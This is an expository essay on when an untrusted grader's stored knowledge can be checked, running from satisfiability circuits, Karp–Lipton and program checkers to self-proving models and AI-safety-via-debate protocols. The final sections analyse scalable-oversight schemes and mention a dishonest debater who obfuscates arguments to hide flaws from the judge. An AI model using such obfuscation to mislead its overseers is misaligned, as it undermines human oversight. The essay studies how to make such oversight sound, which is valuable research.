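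Facts can be stored in checkable form when there are few of them. If only polynomially many inputs of each length have the answer yes, the advice can contain a proof for each one. For example, if a grader stored a thousand theorems with their proofs, we could check the proofs instead of trusting the grader. We would have to trust it if it stored only the statements.

### A satisfiability circuit that may be wrong

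Suppose someone supplies a circuit C and claims that it decides satisfiability for all formulas up to some length. We give it the formula

(x or y) and (not x or y) and (x or not y),

and it returns yes. We can turn this verdict into something we can test by fixing the variables one at a time.

1. If x is false, the formula shrinks to "y and not y". C returns no for this, so we make x true.
2. With x true, the formula shrinks to "y". If y is false too, nothing satisfies it and C returns no, so we make y true.
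3. We put x = true and y = true into the original formula. Every bracket contains something true, so the formula is satisfiable.

The last step does not use C, so it proves the yes even if C is unreliable elsewhere. If C had wrongly returned yes for "y and not y", we would have continued with x false, ended with an assignment that fails the test, and answered "don't know". The procedure also cannot answer yes for a formula that has no satisfying assignment. For example, if we add a fourth bracket, (not x or not y), no assignment satisfies the formula, so none passes the test, whatever C returns.

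If C had returned no for the original formula, we would have had no assignment to test and no sign of a mistake. With two variables we could try all four assignments, but a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. The search that confirms a yes for a formula of that size needs only about 100 further queries.

Satisfiability is *self-reducible*, meaning that one can solve it for a formula by solving it for simpler formulas. Goldreich and Meir present a theorem of Lance Fortnow, Rahul Santhanam and Ryan Williams that uses this property to show that NP is contained in P/poly if and only if NP equals ONP. So if good advice for satisfiability exists, it also exists in a form that makes every yes checkable. Making every no checkable as well would put satisfiability in YP and give every unsatisfiable formula a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. NP would then equal coNP, the class of problems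 whose no-answers have short proofs, and most theorists doubt that it does.

Whether a grader's stored knowledge can be checked depends on the proposed answer. If the answer is an assignment, the grader can test it directly and needs no stored knowledge. If the answer is "satisfiable" and the grader accepts it, a user can check that acceptance by querying the grader about simpler formulas. This method can't check the grader's acceptance of "unsatisfiable".

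### The Karp–Lipton theorem

The same step proves the theorem of Karp and Lipton that makes small circuits for satisfiability seem unlikely. The theorem concerns the *polynomial hierarchy*, which extends NP by alternating "there is" with "for every". In an NP problem, the question is whether there is a string that passes an efficient test. On the second level, the question might be whether, for every string y, there is a string z such that the pair passes a test R. Higher levels have more alternations.

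Suppose satisfiability has polynomial-size circuits. For any given y, finding a suitable z is an NP search, so fixing the bits of z one at a time gives a small circuit D that outputs a z whenever one exists. The claim "for every y there is a z such that R(y, z)" is then equivalent to

there is a circuit D such that, for every y, R(y, D(y)).

If the first claim is true, a correct D makes the second true. If the first is false, some y has no suitable z, so every circuit fails on that y and the second claim is false too. An incorrect circuit can't change this, because R tests whatever it outputs. The two claims are therefore equivalent, and "for every … there is" can be replaced with "there is … for every". Repeating the exchange reduces any number of alternations to two, so the whole hierarchy collapses to its second level. Karp and Lipton credited this final form to Michael Sipser.

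Later work has made the collapse much deeper. In *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse*, Hirsch and Volkovich (2026) divide the use of advice into three parts. A generator writes the string knowing only the input length, a tester checks the string without seeing the input, and a decoder applies it to the input. They prove that if NP is contained in P/poly, every problem in the hierarchy has advice that a generator with a limited oracle can write. The tester accepts exactly one string for each input length, and that string also serves to refute every other candidate. So if good advice for satisfiability existed, there would also be comparatively modest ways to find and certify advice for far harder problems.

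The theorem gives a reason to doubt that any choice of weights could make a series of polynomial-size graders correctly judge whether each possible formula is satisfiable, or solve any other NP-complete problem. It is not a proof, because nobody has shown that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse. The theorem also doesn't apply to graders that are right only about most formulas, or only about the formulas people send them.

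### Checking both verdicts

For some problems, we can check a "no" answer as well. Consider the question "Does N have a factor between 2 and k?" For N = 2,047 and k = 20, the right answer is no. Suppose we have a circuit that is meant to answer all such questions. We can use it to find the smallest factor, 23, in about six queries by varying k and halving the range each time, and division gives the other factor, 89. We then check that 23 × 89 is 2,047 and that both factors are prime, which a polynomial-time test can do. This proves that 23 is the smallest factor, so the "no" is correct. If wrong answers from the circuit leave us without a complete list of prime factors, we answer "don't know". So if this problem has polynomial-size circuits, it belongs to YP.

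Whether a circuit's verdicts can be used to find a proof depends on how the question is worded. A circuit that only decides whether a number is composite gives no obvious way to find its factors. Goldreich and Meir make the general point that the argument for satisfiability requires a way to construct proofs from verdicts, and not every NP problem with small circuits is known to have one.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan had developed a more general idea, the *program checker*, in the late 1980s. A checker receives a program P, an input x and P's answer on x. It may run P on other inputs but does not examine P's code. If P is right on every input, the checker must approve the answer. If P is wrong on x, the checker must report a fault with high probability. Each check covers only the answer on x, so P may have undetected faults on other inputs.

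The standard example is deciding whether two graphs G and H are *isomorphic*, meaning that relabelling the nodes of one turns it into the other. If P returns yes, the checker can find the relabelling step by step and test it, much as with satisfiability. If P returns no, the checker tosses a coin, randomly relabels the nodes of G on heads or H on tails, and asks P whether the result is isomorphic to G. If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct P returns yes after heads and no after tails. If they are isomorphic, the relabelled graph carries no information about the toss, so P's answer fails to match it half the time. The probability that a false no survives 20 tosses is about one in a million.

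The check requires P to be a fixed function, whose answer to one query does not depend on earlier ones. A grader with fixed weights meets this requirement if every query is a fresh prompt and its verdicts involve no randomness. But the check also relies on a special property of graphs. Scrambling one of the two graphs hides which one it was exactly when the answer "no" is wrong. Few questions people would send to a grader have a known counterpart to this property.

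### Certifying weights before use

So far, each check has happened after the input arrived. Developers would rather examine a grader once and then rely on it. *A Full Characterization of Quantum Advice* defines a stricter form of YP, called YP\*, in which an efficient algorithm tests the advice before receiving any input. *A note on input-oblivious unambiguous hierarchies* traces this class to Kämper's 1991 work.

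Efficient tests of this kind are hard to find. For the prime bases, the tester would have to show that no composite of a given length passes for every base. One counterexample and its factors would refute the claim, but confirming it for thirteen bases at 81 bits took a supercomputer.

A tester can do much more if it can question a powerful prover. In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with an efficient verifier that may toss coins. *Completeness* means the prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and *soundness* means no prover is likely to convince it of a false one. The theorem IP = PSPACE states that the claims provable this way are exactly those a machine can decide with polynomial memory.

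Goldreich and Meir apply this to advice for problems in both PSPACE and P/poly. The prover sends a circuit and claims that it is right on every input of length n. One could check this claim in polynomial space by trying all 2ⁿ inputs in turn and reusing the same memory, so the claim has an interactive proof. After accepting the proof, the verifier keeps the circuit and no longer needs the prover. The same method would work for the weaker claim that a grader errs on at most 1 per cent of inputs, since counting errors also takes little memory.

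In principle, one could certify the weights of a good grader for any problem in PSPACE. But the prover may need exponential time, and someone must first define the right verdict precisely enough for a machine to compute it.

Testing the grader on questions with known answers takes fewer resources. Aaronson uses this method to check an untrusted quantum state that serves as advice. The verifier has a polynomial number of random test inputs with trusted labels and accepts only a state that gives the right answers on them. Any state that passes is right on most inputs from the same source, though not necessarily on all.

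For ordinary weights, the number of test questions needed depends heavily on whether the weights are fixed before the test is drawn. If they are, a grader that errs on more than 1 per cent of questions has less than one chance in a thousand of getting 700 random questions all right. A single fixed test that must catch every bad setting of a trillion 16-bit weights needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ questions, by the counting argument that Chatterjee and Sudijono use for short networks. A small test is therefore good evidence about a grader only if it did not influence the choice of weights.

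### Models that prove their answers

Another approach is to have the model prove each answer, without certifying its weights. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed such *self-proving models* in 2024. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes them as models that give an answer and then prove it to a verifier in an interactive proof.

For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 42 and 30 could return 6 together with the numbers −2 and 3. A verifier can then check, without using the model's weights, that 6 divides both 42 and 30 and that −2 × 42 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 42 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6.

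*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that the soundness of an interactive proof must hold against every prover, while a self-proving model's success in convincing the verifier is averaged over some distribution of inputs. Bad weights therefore make the model less useful, but the verifier still has only a small chance of accepting a false answer. This closely resembles the second condition of YP, with the weights as the untrusted string and "don't know" as the result of a failed proof.

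All this requires a verifier that is not itself trained. According to Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), self-proving models rely on hand-crafted verifiers, as does a related method for proving that a learned model is accurate on most inputs from a given source. If a learned grader replaced the verifier, we would again have to ask whether its weights are right. *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that completeness and soundness do not automatically hold when the verifier is a language model with fixed weights, because near the limits of its competence it may reject good arguments or miss flaws in bad ones.

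### A learned judge in theories of oversight

Some proposals for supervising AI systems have a judge of limited ability oversee much more capable models. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides who wins. To analyse this, they replace the person with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm H. H can solve problems in P by answering directly and problems in NP by checking a solution proposed by one model. With perfect play and polynomially many turns, a suitable H can solve any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate.

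One example is counting primes. Alice states how many primes there are up to some limit and how many up to half of it. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice divides that half again, and so on until they disagree about a single number. H then tests that number. If the limit is 3,000, the right count is 430, and about twelve rounds of debate settle it.

But suppose H tests for primes with base 2 alone. It counts 2,047 as prime, so a debater who defends the correct count, 430, can be led to that number and lose. Perfect play now produces 431, the number of integers up to 3,000 that pass H's test. The theorem still holds, but it is about H's verdicts, and H has the wrong advice. If the rules allowed Alice to point out that 2,047 is 23 × 89, H could multiply the factors instead of relying on its list for that number.

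Giving the judge advice does not weaken debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that when polynomial-size circuits judge the debates, the solvable problems are those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with an advice string. One debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate in the judge's circuit, and the other, Bob, points to a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only Bob's pointer and three of Alice's values, about 43 bits for a circuit with a trillion gates.

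This procedure confirms that somebody evaluated the circuit correctly. If the circuit is a trained network, its weights are among the constants, which the procedure takes as given. The procedure also requires everyone to know the circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where the judge is a language model or other opaque system.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as a black box that returns answers but has no code to inspect. IP = PSPACE fails for computations that consult a black box, which is one reason to use two debaters instead of one prover. The paper proves that the honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, while the judge consults the black box only a constant number of times.

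Chen and colleagues show that a single prover can be enough if the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong. The verifier can then check a sample of the answers. They suggest making human judgement robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority. Repetition may help less with a trained judge, because the same weights produce the answer to every version of a question, so the errors may all be in the same direction.

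The most recent form of debate addresses a different weakness. A dishonest debater may break an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the flaw, even if both sides know there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which one model, the prover, breaks the claim into parts and another, the estimator, assigns each part a probability. The prover must then say which probability is wrong, and in which direction. An honest estimator can win on average with about as much computation as its opponent uses. An honest prover can win only if it finds a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false, and three later co-authors found and corrected the error.

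### Guarantees that depend on the weights

These papers do not cover how their theorems would change if the judge's stored knowledge could be wrong. The table is an inference from their definitions, on the assumption that a trained grader supplies the judge's answers in every row except the first, where the trained part is the prover.

| Method | What holds for any weights | What depends on the weights being right |
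|---|---|---|
| Self-proving model with a fixed verifier | accepted answers are almost certainly right | how often the model gets an answer accepted |
| Debate with a polynomial-time judge | perfect play gives the result that the judge's own verdicts imply | whether that result is true |
| Doubly-efficient debate | the side that is right by the grader's answers can win in polynomial time, with few queries | whether those answers match human judgement |
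| Prover–estimator debate | an estimator that is right by the grader's answers can hold its own at a comparable cost | whether it is defending the truth, and whether true claims have stable arguments by the grader's standard |

In the last two rows, the middle column also requires the debaters to be able to predict the grader. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the debaters access to the same black box as the judge, arguing that capable models can predict what people would say. But a grader that replaces those people may answer differently, and where it does, a debater that argues from what people would say could lose even when it is right.

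Irving and colleagues expected trained models to judge most debates in place of people, because human time is expensive. They reasoned that the model judge would need less training data than the debaters, since judging is easier than debating. They proposed showing some debates to both a person and the model to see how closely their judgments match. This is a test with trusted labels, so it measures that match only for debates like those in the sample. Training the debaters changes which debates take place, so the comparison would have to be repeated as training continues.

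How much we must trust a learned judge therefore depends on the final question in a debate. If that question is whether 2,047 is prime, a debater can supply the factors, and the judge's stored knowledge hardly matters. If it is whether a contract clause is fair, there may be no proof that a fixed program could check, and the quality of the judge's answer then depends on its weights.
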